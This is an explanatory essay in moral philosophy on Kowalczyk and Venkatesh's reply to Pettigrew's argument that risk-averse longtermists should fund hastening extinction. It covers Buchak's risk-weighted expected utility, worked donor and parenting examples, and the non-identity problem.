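# Kowalczyk and Venkatesh on risk aversion, future people and human extinction

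## Pettigrew's donor and the case for hastening extinction

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, an eleven-page paper in moral philosophy by Kacper Kowalczyk of University College London and Nikhil Venkatesh of the London School of Economics, appeared in *The Monist* in April 2024. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy supported the work. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject an argument that people who want to do the most good should, if caution about risk governs their choice, try to hasten human extinction. They make three objections. First, a person has little reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk, except when acting as their elected representative or legal proxy. Second, such deference may become unworkable for future people, because present choices help determine who those people will be and how they will feel about risk. Third, even a very cautious person should not work to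 hasten extinction, since it may be better to tackle the dangers of the future directly.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh criticise an argument by Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, based on Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice. Pettigrew's argument challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure and improve the long-run future. Longtermists often reason that the future could hold so many lives that even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction does more good, on average, than anything a donor could do for people alive today. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) grants longtermists their ethics and their account of what makes an outcome good. He disputes only how they get from these to a choice when nobody knows which outcome will follow. The Global Priorities Institute,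 an Oxford research centre that closed in July 2025, issued the paper as Working Paper 2-2022. The final version, Pettigrew (2024), appeared in *The Monist* immediately before Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply.

### Two ways to weigh a gamble

Pettigrew introduces the theory with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who is planning a birthday trip. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, however many she has seen, so each counts as one unit of utility.

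To find an option's expected utility, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. In symbols, with *o* standing for an outcome:

EU = Σ p(o) · u(o)

Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and Shapwick Heath has 49. The orthodox theory requires people to maximise expected utility, so it requires Sheila to go to Leighton Moss. Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to take the 49 birds. Economists often explain such caution by supposing that each extra unit of a good matters less to the person who gets it, but that can't explain Sheila's caution, because her hundredth bird is as good as her first. If her caution is rational, something other than her utilities must explain why.

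Buchak puts it in the weights. In her theory a person maximises risk-weighted expected utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the option's possible outcomes as well as on its probability:

REU = Σ [r(p(≥o)) − r(p(>o))] · u(o)

Here p(≥o) is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as *o*, and p(>o) is the probability of getting something better. The risk function r turns probabilities into weights. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and its shape represents the person's risk attitude, or how much weight they give to worse outcomes compared with better ones. If r(x) = x, the bracket equals the probability of *o* and the formula reduces to expected utility. The function r(x) = x² is risk-averse because it gives worse outcomes more weight, while r(x) = √x is risk-seeking.

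Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives an equivalent formula that is easier to use. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each step up to the next-best outcome, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far. For Leighton Moss the worst outcome is 0 and there is one step, of 100 birds, so the total is 100 × r(0.5). Shapwick Heath is worth 49 whatever the risk function, so Sheila should choose it whenever r(0.5) is below 0.49. Very little caution is enough, since if r(x) = x^k, any k above about 1.03 will do. Someone with r(x) = x² would value the gamble at 25 birds, and someone with r(x) = √x at about 71.

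### The donor's three options

Pettigrew then imagines a donor who can either keep a large sum of money, which leaves the status quo, or give it to one of two fictional charities. The Happy Future Fund reduces extinction risks and tries to improve the lives that follow. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

The model has four possible futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live lives of extraordinary pleasure for a billion years. One year of such a life counts as one unit of utility, which gives 10¹⁹ units. In the worst, the long miserable future, humanity survives just as long and in the same numbers, but most lives are full of suffering, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved nearly everyone. Pettigrew assumes that pain can be as bad as pleasure is good and so assigns this future −10¹⁹ units. The other two futures, a catch-all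 of middling outcomes and extinction within a century, fall between these in value.

| Future | Utility | Probability under the status quo | Weight if r(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | about 0.015 |
| Long miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The utilities and probabilities are Pettigrew's, and the weights in the last column follow from Buchak's formula. Pettigrew makes the long happy future a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one. He adopts this generous ratio because longtermists tend to assume something like it, citing the rise in human well-being over the past thousand years.

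A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew mistakenly writes this figure out as "one in ten thousand" instead of one in a hundred thousand.) The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to their original values. Everything that follows depends on this assumption, because it means that a gift that makes survival more likely also makes the long miserable future more likely.

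This hardly matters for expected utility. A gift to the Happy Future Fund adds about 1,010 million units through the extra chance of a long happy future, subtracts about 10 million through the extra chance of a miserable one, and adds another million through the middling futures. The net gain is roughly a billion units, or a billion years of human life at an extraordinary level of well-being. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness for certain, which would add about seven thousand years of ordinary life. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers expected utility by about as much as a gift to the Happy Future Fund raises it.

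If the donor instead has the risk function r(x) = x^1.5, the ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, the status quo second and the Happy Future Fund last. Such a person would value Sheila's gamble at about 35 birds, which Pettigrew regards as only moderate caution. Pettigrew doesn't give the margins, but they are easy to work out. Compared with the status quo, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation gains about 15.2 million units by making the miserable future less likely. It loses 4.8 million from the happy future and 1.5 million from the middling ones, for a net gain of about 9 million. The ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.41.

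Most of the reversal comes from giving almost no weight to a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of a wonderful future. Moving from expected utility to r(x) = x^1.5 cuts the weight of the happy future by a factor of more than three hundred, while raising the weight of the miserable future by only a half. The weights in the table therefore suggest that the donor is not, as one might naturally assume, someone who dreads the worst case.

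So the result depends heavily on how improbable the long happy future is. Suppose both extreme futures are more likely than Pettigrew assumes, but the happy one is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. With r(x) = x^1.5, the donor should again prefer the Happy Future Fund once the long happy future has a probability above roughly one in ten thousand. With r(x) = x², the threshold is near one in a hundred. A moderately cautious donor who gives humanity a one-in-a-thousand chance of flourishing for a billion years, and keeps the same odds against misery, should therefore still give to the Happy Future Fund.

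In his own checks, Pettigrew replaces the 1% probability of extinction with one in six, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, and with one in fifty, the figure then current on the forecasting site Metaculus. He also varies the effect of the donation from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻². For exponents of 1.5 and above, the Quiet End Foundation ranks above the Happy Future Fund in every case. Changes to the utilities can matter more. If art, science and philosophy have value beyond the pleasure people take in them, the long happy future is worth more than 10¹⁹, and the miserable future need not be correspondingly worse. At an exponent of 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation still ranks higher as long as these goods multiply the value of the happy future by no more than 2.5; at 1.6, it ranks higher even with a factor of eight. The ranking also becomes fragile if part of each gift goes to improving whatever future arrives.

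The published version of 2024 keeps the utilities, probabilities and slip of the August 2022 version, but replaces the birdwatcher with a philanthropist who chooses between creating 49 happy lives for certain and an even chance of creating 100. Pettigrew had made a larger change earlier. In the January 2022 draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, the Quiet End Foundation takes equal amounts of probability from all three of the other futures, however unlikely each was to begin with. On that draft's figures, an exponent of only about 1.08 is enough for the full reversal. The proportional rule in the later versions is a fairer test, and makes Pettigrew's conclusion harder to reach.

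### From one donor's caution to everyone's

Pettigrew draws two arguments from this model. One uses the donor's own risk attitude. It assumes that Buchak's theory of choice is correct. It also assumes that a person applying the theory to moral questions should use their own probabilities and risk function, provided both are reasonable, but take the utilities from morality. Given the figures above, a moderately risk-averse donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation. A risk-neutral donor can accept every premise and still fund extinction prevention.

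The other argument applies whatever the donor's own attitude to risk. It replaces that attitude with an aggregate risk attitude, which combines those of everyone the choice affects and gives extra weight to the more risk-averse. Pettigrew cites experimental evidence that most people are risk-averse, expects this to remain true, and infers that the aggregate may well be risk-averse enough to rank the Quiet End Foundation first. His motivating case is a lead hiker who must choose for a whole roped party, some of whom would rather turn back.

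Buchak had already proposed a rule for choosing on behalf of one other person. Under her Risk Principle (2017), one uses that person's risk attitude if one knows it, and otherwise assumes "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". By "within reason" she excludes attitudes that are coherent but unreasonable. Mogensen reports that she puts the limit of reasonable caution close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, which makes r(0.5) equal to one sixth. Among power functions, that corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, far above the 1.41 at which Pettigrew's ranking flips. Buchak herself extends the principle to large groups of future people, whose attitudes nobody knows, and uses it to support strong action on climate change.

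Pettigrew thinks the principle has "a kernel of truth" but is too strong. Under Buchak's rule, we may not take a risk for an acquaintance even if the evidence leaves only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it, because we do not strictly know their attitude. Buchak's defence is that a person choosing for someone else should do what nobody could fault. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to choose chocolate for an acquaintance, but if most people would accept a risk, that is not reason enough to impose it when a sizeable minority would refuse. Pettigrew agrees about the sizeable minority, but he doubts that the one person in a million would have any real complaint against someone who had followed very good evidence.

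A similar worry arises for groups. It seems reasonable to be cautious enough to oppose nuclear power, yet a government may build reactors when the great majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers. Pettigrew also limits the principle to choices that risk harm. Someone booking a holiday for two might have to choose between Budapest, which is sure to be very good, and Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful. They may pick Bucharest even if their companion is cautious, because the worst outcome is still a good holiday.

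Pettigrew's revised principle has three clauses, all restricted to decisions that might harm the people concerned:

- When choosing for one person whose risk attitude is uncertain, combine the attitudes they might have. Take account of how likely each is, but give the more risk-averse ones more weight than the evidence alone would.
- When choosing for a group whose members differ, combine their attitudes, with extra weight for the more risk-averse members.
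- When it is uncertain which attitudes the group contains, or which people will exist to be affected, form the aggregate for each possible population. Then combine those aggregates by likelihood, again with a tilt towards caution.

Pettigrew leaves open how large the tilt should be and how to combine people's attitudes to risk. As an illustration he suggests a weighted average of everyone's risk functions, but this creates a problem for his argument. If the weight is split between risk-neutral people and people with r(x) = x², then on the donor model's figures the Quiet End Foundation beats the status quo only if the risk-neutral share is below about 2%. For a very small probability x² is almost zero, so nearly all the weight on the long happy future comes from the risk-neutral people, and a few of them are enough to keep it large. Averaging therefore supports Pettigrew's conclusion only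 if it nearly ignores everyone except the risk-averse, which is what he found too strong in Buchak. Another way of combining attitudes might avoid this, but Pettigrew does not supply one, and he claims only to have made the conclusion "pretty plausible". Buchak is still working on the underlying question, and in a July 2026 conference talk set out a schema for principles of taking risks on another's behalf, covering both known and unknown attitudes (Buchak 2026).

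Pettigrew does not advise anyone to fund extinction. In the working paper he says that many readers will take the result as a refutation of the longtermists' ethics or of their account of value, and that he is agnostic about which lesson to draw. In the published version he goes a little further and says that the conclusions seem wrong to him, but that he cannot find where the argument fails. He offers the argument as a challenge to longtermists, who need to justify ranking gambles by expected utility because so much of what they recommend depends on it.

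## The two beneficiaries and the lead hiker: should other people's risk attitudes count?

Pettigrew's wider conclusion is that even a donor who is comfortable with risk should fund extinction. This follows only if donors must replace their own risk attitude with one drawn from everyone affected. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason for donors to do this. They argue from the dilemma that a person's preferences about taking risks either reflect that person's best interest or do not.

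If a person's risk preferences do not reflect their interests, they express only the person's own judgement about how to pursue their goals when outcomes are uncertain. Buchak understands risk preferences this way. On her account, a cautious person judges it better to secure a good worst outcome than a good best one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that someone who wants to further that person's interests has little reason to adopt this judgement, unless they are acting as a legal proxy or an elected representative. If the preferences do reflect the person's interests, there is an obvious reason to follow them, but doing so brings several plausible moral principles into conflict.

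### Ann and Bob

In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example, a policy-maker must choose between two policies that affect only Ann and Bob. What each of them gets depends on which of three states turns out to be actual:

| | State 1 (1%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | small | small | small |
| First policy, Bob | large | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy, Ann | large | nothing | small |
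| Second policy, Bob | small | small | nothing |

The first policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. The second gives Ann a 1% chance of the large benefit, a 1% chance of nothing, and otherwise the small benefit, and it gives Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit. Both can reasonably prefer the first policy. Ann would otherwise be giving up a sure thing, while Bob will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger benefit. Many people choose like this, a pattern economists call the Allais paradox. Buchak's theory can accommodate it, but expected utility theory can't.

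Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give no figures, so suppose that the small benefit is worth 10, the large one is worth 50, and both people have the risk function r(x) = x². Ann then values the first policy at 10 and the second at 9.805, while Bob values them at 0.005 and 0.004. Both therefore prefer the first policy, and with this risk function they would do so whenever the large benefit is between four and two hundred times the small one. If Ann and Bob maximised expected utility, they could never both prefer the first policy, because Ann would prefer it only if the large benefit were less than twice the small one, and Bob only if it were more than twice.

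If risk preferences reflect interests, the first policy is in everyone's interest, which seems to make it better. But comparing the policies within each column of the table suggests otherwise. In state 3 the policies do the same thing. In states 1 and 2 they provide the same two benefits but swap the recipients. An impartial policy-maker doesn't care who gets which benefit, so she should find the outcomes equally good in every state, and therefore the policies equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that if the first policy imposed a burden on a third party, it is hard to see how anyone could justify that burden to them.

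Four claims are therefore incompatible:

- People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
- Those preferences are risk-averse in a way that Buchak's theory allows.
- If everyone affected would be better served by one policy than by another, it is the better policy.
- Impartiality requires indifference between two policies when each pattern of benefits is equally likely under both.

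Kowalczyk and Venkatesh would drop the first, at least if Buchak is right about rational preference. Dropping it removes one reason to defer to Ann and Bob's caution. It doesn't make them irrational, since a rational person can prefer something that is not in their best interest.

In a note, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that one could also avoid the clash by replacing the fourth claim, which they call outcome impartiality, with prospect impartiality. This principle requires indifference only between policies that give people the same pattern of individual prospects. Under the first policy, one person is certain of a small benefit and the other has a 1% chance of a large one. Nobody has either of those prospects under the second policy, so prospect impartiality allows the first to be better. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find both principles plausible and point out that they are compatible, so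 assuming one does not beg the question against people attracted to the other. That is true, but someone who accepts only prospect impartiality still avoids the clash.

Mogensen uses a case with the same structure to show a drawback of this escape. The policies' outcomes are equally good in every state, so anyone who strictly prefers the first policy must care about something besides how good the outcomes are. Many moral philosophers would accept that, but consequentialists would not, because they hold that the value of outcomes alone determines what we ought to do. Pettigrew's argument is addressed to longtermists who reason as consequentialists.

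Pettigrew had already answered a similar objection in the working paper. His example also has an Ann and a Bob, but they are a different pair, one risk-neutral and the other slightly cautious, with r(x) = x^1.4. Option A gives the neutral person 12 units or −8 on the toss of a fair coin, and gives the cautious person 0 either way. Option B gives that gamble to the cautious person and 1 unit for certain to the neutral one. Both prefer A, because the neutral person values the gamble at 2, which is more than 1, and the cautious person values it at about −0.42, which is less than 0. Yet B produces one more unit in total whichever way the coin lands, so any plausible theory based on total welfare will recommend it, including expected utility theory. Pettigrew concludes that the problem arises because people's risk attitudes differ, and is not peculiar to his view.

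That diagnosis can't be right for Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's case, in which Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk. The philosopher Jacob Nebel made the same objection in a comment on *longtermism risk and extinction*, Pettigrew's forum version of the paper. He noted that even when everyone has the same attitude to risk, they can all prefer an option that guarantees a worse outcome, provided that attitude isn't neutral. Another commenter proposed including each person's caution in the measure of welfare, so that harms to a cautious person would count for more and benefits for less. Pettigrew replied that it would be strange for a benefit to add less good to the world because of the recipient's attitude to risk.

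The other half of his answer, that everyone who maximises total welfare has this problem, is true only if people's interests are measured by their risk preferences. If we measure interests by expected utility instead, Ann loses 0.3 units under the first policy and Bob gains 0.3, so there is no shared interest to override. Pettigrew applies one risk function to total welfare, and the totals in the three states are 60, 10 and 10 under either policy, so on his view the policies tie whatever the risk function. He has in effect given up the third claim, so the example doesn't show that his view is inconsistent. But he then can't say that we should defer to people's risk attitudes because it is good for them.

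### Respecting a person's will

The other side of the dilemma needs more defence than Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give it. They spend one sentence on the claim that other people have little reason to follow someone's mere judgement about risk. A natural reply is that people may be entitled to have their own judgement followed in their own affairs, whether or not it serves them best.

Mogensen develops this reply through the idea of paternalism. On one account, I act paternalistically towards someone if I act for her sake without treating her will as authoritative about what I should do for her. I do that if I gamble on her behalf using my own risk attitude. Many philosophers add that a paternalist must think the other person less capable of looking after herself, but I may regard her attitude as just as reasonable as mine. Mogensen grants that my gamble may therefore not count as paternalism.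 He thinks the core of the wrong remains, and that it is in one way harder to excuse, because I can't claim to know better than she does.

This fits the exceptions that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make for proxies and representatives, whose job is partly to carry out other people's wishes. It is unclear how much further the duty extends. A doctor or a mountain guide is responsible for particular people. A donor who pays for asteroid detection affects billions of people, none of whom has the kind of authority over the donation that they have over their own medical treatment.

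Mogensen argues that even if the duty does extend that far, it would not support Pettigrew's procedure. In his case, two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, have the same wealth, risk function and way of turning dollars into welfare. One gamble gives Afryea $1 million for certain and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million. The other gives Afryea an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and gives Beom-seok an 11% chance of $1 million. As with Ann and Bob, both prefer the first gamble, and in every state the two gambles distribute the same sums.

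To take their shared caution into account, we can either work out what each gamble is worth to each person and add up the results, or add up the welfare in each outcome and apply the risk function to the totals. For Ann and Bob, adding up the individual values gives 10.005 for the first policy and 9.809 for the second, while applying the risk function to the totals gives 10.005 for both. Pettigrew uses the totals. But Buchak defends deference by saying that we should take "only the risks that no one could reasonably reject", and choosing the policy that both people like less seems to fail that test.

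Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) replies to a draft of Mogensen's paper. Pettigrew says that utilitarianism fixes how good each outcome is but leaves open which probabilities and which risk function to use. Suppose Asa thinks a stock index is 50% likely to rise and Bea thinks 25%, on the same evidence and with equally reasonable starting points. A utilitarian choosing for both of them needs a probability, and might well look for one that can be justified to each. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of risk. In his view, we owe the people affected a justification of the probabilities and risk function we use, and not, or not primarily, of the resulting choice.

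He then tests this on a hard case. Asa and Bea now agree that the index is as likely to rise as not, and both are risk-averse. They can have 2 units each for certain, or a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other, depending on the index. If r(0.5) is below 0.4, both prefer the certain 2. But the gamble yields 5 units in total and the certain option yields only 4, so Pettigrew would choose the gamble whatever their attitudes to risk. If they protested, he would say that they had been solving a different problem, since each cared about their own utility and he cared about the total.

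Mogensen answers this in his published paper. If the pursuit of good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and it doesn't favour any particular risk function, then we have no special moral reason to use one rather than another. A duty to use the risk function of the people affected must come from some further ideal of respect. He finds it implausible that such an ideal would determine which risk function we use but let us ignore what both people want. We can't defend choosing the option they disliked by telling them it came out best on their own risk function, when it ties for best on every other risk function too.

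Mogensen has the stronger argument. Pettigrew's position is consistent, but in these cases it gives people a say only over something that doesn't affect the result. Respect for people's wills may be a better reason to consider their risk attitudes than Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge, but it is a reason to give people what they would choose for themselves. Pettigrew could not easily base his argument on such respect instead, because consequentialists would have to reject that basis and because, Mogensen argues, it fails for people who may never exist.

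### Why should caution count for more?

Pettigrew also needs the cautious to have more influence than their numbers would give them. This means taking the complaint "you risked too much" more seriously than "you risked too little". Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that Buchak herself concedes this looks unprincipled. The main reason to accept it is that it fits our judgements about particular cases.

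Pettigrew's main case is a party of hikers roped together. Their leader has reached a treacherous section where the rope no longer offers much protection, and if she falls, they will all fall and be very badly injured. Once they start up it, climbing back down will be nearly impossible. The weather is changing and she has no time to consult the others. After years of climbing with them, she knows that they all assign the same value as she does to reaching the summit, descending safely and being injured. She also knows that three of the eight are cautious enough to want to turn back, while the other five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

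The lead hiker may have reason to turn back even if cautious hikers get no extra weight. Suppose the summit is worth 100, a safe descent 75 and an injury 0, with an 80% chance of reaching the top. Five risk-neutral hikers value the climb at 80. If the other three have the risk function r(x) = x², they value it at 64. The average over all eight is then 74, so the leader should turn back even if everyone counts equally. If the three instead have r(x) = x^1.5, the average is about 77, and each of them would have to count about two and a half times as much as each of the others for turning back to be the better choice. So the example supports giving extra weight to caution only if we would still want her to descend when the minority is only mildly cautious.

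Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation is that the leader should avoid significant risks of harm to which the others have not consented. They claim only that such a duty accounts better for popular intuitions, not that it exists. One might object that the hikers consented when they joined a dangerous climb. If so, the explanation no longer implies that the leader should turn back. Perhaps they agreed only to the ordinary dangers of the route, not to a section where one slip would bring everyone down, but that reads a lot into an agreement nobody spelled out.

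In a more awkward variation, the leader knows that all eight would go on but still can't ask them. Nobody has consented to this section of the route, so a duty to avoid unconsented harm seems to require her to descend, yet many people would think she may continue. If she may continue because she knows they would accept the risk, then their risk attitudes justify her decision even though they haven't consented.

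Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's next case is a patient who agrees to a risky medical procedure that is beneficial in expectation. It seems permissible to go ahead without knowing the patient's risk attitude. They say Pettigrew's view seems to imply otherwise, because the patient might well be risk-averse. But Pettigrew's revised principle combines the attitudes the patient might have, and it forbids the procedure only if the combination is cautious enough. Suppose a cure is worth 100, the patient's present condition 50 and failure 0. With a 90% chance of success, someone with r(x) = x² values the procedure at 81, and even a patient at about Buchak's limit of reasonable caution values it at 76, both above 50. With a 60% chance, the procedure is still beneficial in expectation, but someone with r(x) = x² values it at only 36, so the objection has some force.

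A patient who hears the odds and agrees has probably also shown that they find the risk acceptable, and Pettigrew's principle can take account of that evidence. A better case for Kowalczyk and Venkatesh would be a patient who tells the doctor to do whatever seems best, because that consent still seems to matter even though it reveals little about the patient's attitude to risk.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's last example is that it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of an equivalent amount of cash, even if they may be cautious. Suppose the choice is between £10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of £1,000, and every pound is worth the same to the recipient. If their risk function is r(x) = x², the ticket is worth only 10p to them, so a rule that favoured the cautious in every choice would make it wrong to give the ticket. Pettigrew avoids this by restricting the rule to choices that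 might cause harm. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that if the account has to include harm anyway, it is more natural to appeal directly to avoiding harm.

The point about the raffle is fair, but harm alone does not explain Pettigrew's verdict on nuclear power. A duty not to harm people without their consent lets a government build reactors against a minority's wishes only if the risk to the objectors does not count as significant.

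In the January 2022 draft, Pettigrew suggests another reason for the tilt. If bold people mostly live in the futures that turn out well, and cautious people in those that turn out badly, then the cautious suffer the harm and should count for more. This reason does not apply to the hikers, since a fall would injure all eight.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention two more even-handed ways to take account of other people's attitudes. One is to adopt the average of all reasonable risk attitudes, which gives every reasonable complaint equal weight. For Pettigrew's donor, this favours preventing extinction. Suppose the average runs evenly over exponents from 1 (risk-neutral) to 2.6 (roughly Buchak's limit), leaving out risk-seeking attitudes. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation then loses about 60 million units by making the long happy future less likely, and gains only about 18 million by making the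 miserable one less likely. The other way is to rank one option above another only if it ranks higher on every reasonable attitude. This gives the donor no ranking of the two charities, because risk-neutral and moderately cautious people rank them in opposite orders, so it neither recommends hastening extinction nor rules it out.

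## The two possible children: why the aggregate fails for future people

The hikers on the rope are a fixed group, so their leader can at least ask how cautious the group is. A donor who hopes to shape the next billion years chooses for people who do not exist yet, and the donation may affect who they will be.

Derek Parfit made this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem, famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parents who wait a few months to conceive have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. A large policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. Suppose such a policy gives later generations lives that are worth living but much poorer than the lives other people would have had without it. The policy seems wrong, yet it has not made any of them worse off, since they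 would never have existed without it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice can also determine which attitudes to risk will exist. They think this threatens to make the aggregate risk attitude unworkable for future people.

### Earlier or later?

In their example, a prospective parent can have a child in her turbulent twenties or in her stable thirties. The earlier child is equally likely to have a very happy life or a very unhappy one, and would grow up to seek stability and avoid risk. The later child would be a different person, who is certain to have a merely satisfied life and would come to despise stability and seek risk.

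Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give no figures, so suppose the very happy life is worth 100, the satisfied life 40 and the very unhappy life 0, where 0 is simply the bottom of the scale.

| | Risk function | Value of the early gamble | Value of the later, certain life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid child, born earlier | x² | 25 | 40 |
| Bold child, born later | √x | about 71 | 40 |

If the parent has the timid child, that child's attitude is the only one to aggregate, and it favours having waited. If she has the bold child, the aggregate favours having gone ahead in her twenties. With these two risk functions, this happens whenever the satisfied life is worth between 25 and 71.

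Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find this puzzling for three reasons. First, which option is right depends on which one the parent will choose, so the principle cannot guide her, since she arguably cannot decide if she already knows what she will decide. Second, she acts wrongly whatever she does. Third, if she waits, she acts wrongly by having a child who is certain of a satisfied life, merely because that child will like risk. This third result is the hardest to accept, because the bold child's liking for risk counts in favour of a gamble that the bold child could never have faced. A child born in the parent's twenties would have been somebody else.

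Pettigrew restricts his principle to choices that might harm the people concerned. The example works just as well under this restriction if the very unhappy life is worse than no life at all, which is how Pettigrew describes some lives in the long miserable future. If that life is still worth living, the restriction might exclude the example, because the timid child has arguably suffered no harm by coming into existence.

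### Judging each life by its own attitude

Philosophers know a similar puzzle about people whose preferences change, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take an example from one of Pettigrew's own books. Someone hopes to write a great novel. Writing it would satisfy her but also raise her literary standards so far that she would regret the book. If she never wrote it, she would keep her present standards, feel unsatisfied and regret not writing it.

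The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, discusses someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He answers that what counts is how she feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it had she never led it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh quote his slogan, "No cross-world intervention is allowed". On this rule the aspiring novelist should write her book, because that life will satisfy her more than the other would.

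The rule values the gamble at 25, using the timid child's attitude to risk, and the satisfied life at 40, using the bold child's. The parent should therefore wait, and the answer is the same after she has waited. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say that the rule could favour either child, depending on further details. But on their own description of the case, it seems to favour the bold child, at least if one scale measures both children's welfare. A certain outcome has the same value on every risk function, and they have already assumed that the satisfied life is better than the gamble under the timid attitude.

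Their counterexample to the rule is another case, "City or Suburb?". The parent's life will always be turbulent, and any child she has is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy wherever they live. Before conceiving, she must choose between a quiet suburb, where the child would grow up risk-averse, and a hectic city centre, where the child would grow up risk-seeking. The suburb is a slightly more pleasant place to be a child.

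Suppose the city child's life will be worth 100 or 0, and the suburb adds 5 to each outcome. On any one risk function, the suburb is better by 5. But Bykvist's rule uses a different function for each place. The suburb is worth 5 + 100 × 0.25 = 30 by the timid child's attitude to risk, and the city is worth about 71 by the bold child's. The rule therefore requires the parent to move to the city, although the suburb offers better outcomes with the same probabilities. It would require this even if the suburb added 45 to each outcome, which is nearly half the difference between a very unhappy life and a very happy one.

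Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that no one should have to create the child with the worse prospects. They also object that the parent's risk attitude changes with the option she is considering. Buchak's own theory counts this as irrational because it requires one coherent attitude across all the options.

In the abstract of *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes the general difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are not stable. The novelist's case is easier because her standards help determine how satisfying her life is, whereas a child's boldness has no such effect. A bold child who ends up very unhappy is no less unhappy for having liked risk, so the city's lead of 41 points comes entirely from the change of risk function. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have already argued against the view that risk preferences reflect people's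 interests, which might have been a reason to treat those points as a real gain.

One repair, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not discuss, is to first remove any option that ranks below another on every attitude that might come to exist, and then apply Bykvist's rule to what is left. This removes the city and still implies that the parent in the earlier case should wait. But the repair fails when the attitudes rank the options differently, even by a small margin. Suppose a suburban life is worth 80 or 45 and a city life 100 or 0. The city ranks higher by about 1 point on the bold attitude, and the suburb ranks higher by about 29 on the timid one, so neither option is removed. Under Bykvist's rule, the city then comes out ahead by 17 points.

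### Pooling the possible populations

A web search by title finds no published reply to *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* from 2024 to 2026, although such a search could easily miss a reply inside a work on a wider subject. Pettigrew commented on the paper before publication, but his most relevant answers are in the working paper it criticises.

Pettigrew admits that it is hard to combine the attitudes of different possible populations, but says it is certain that if you would reject a risky option on behalf of each population taken alone, you should also reject it when you do not know which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take this to mean that the case for caution holds as long as every possible population is risk-averse in aggregate. They reply that this condition is unlikely to be met, and that even if it is, the puzzles return if the populations are risk-averse to different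 degrees.

Replacing the bold child in the earlier example with a mildly cautious one, whose risk function is x^1.2, supports them. By that child's attitude, the gamble is worth about 44, still more than the satisfied life at 40, so each child's attitude again favours the other option. However, Pettigrew's condition is stricter than the one they answer. It requires every population to reject the particular option, but the mildly cautious child would accept the gamble. If the satisfied life were worth 50, both children would reject the gamble and there would be no puzzle. So Pettigrew's condition gives sound advice where it applies, but none in the hard cases. It would apply to his donor only if every possible population were cautious enough to prefer the Quiet End Foundation, which requires an exponent of about 1.41 or more.

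In his January 2022 draft, Pettigrew gives a reason to doubt that all future people would be cautious. Human caution may have evolved because people lived in small groups, with scarce resources, and occasionally faced decisions with very high stakes. In a long happy future those pressures might disappear, and people would have up to a billion years to become bolder. He answers that it is unclear what would make them bolder, and that many cautious people would live before the change was complete. The second point is weak, since even a transition lasting a million years would be only a thousandth of that future. The August 2022 version leaves out this discussion.

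Pettigrew's broader answer is the third clause of his principle, which pools the possible populations by likelihood, with a tilt towards caution. Pooling produces a single attitude, and any single attitude ranks the suburb above the city. It also gives a verdict on the two children, which depends on the weights. If the timid and bold risk functions have equal weight, the gamble is worth about 48 and the parent should have the child early. If the timid function has slightly more than twice the weight of the bold one, she should wait. Pettigrew does not say how large the tilt should be, so his clause does not determine what she should do.

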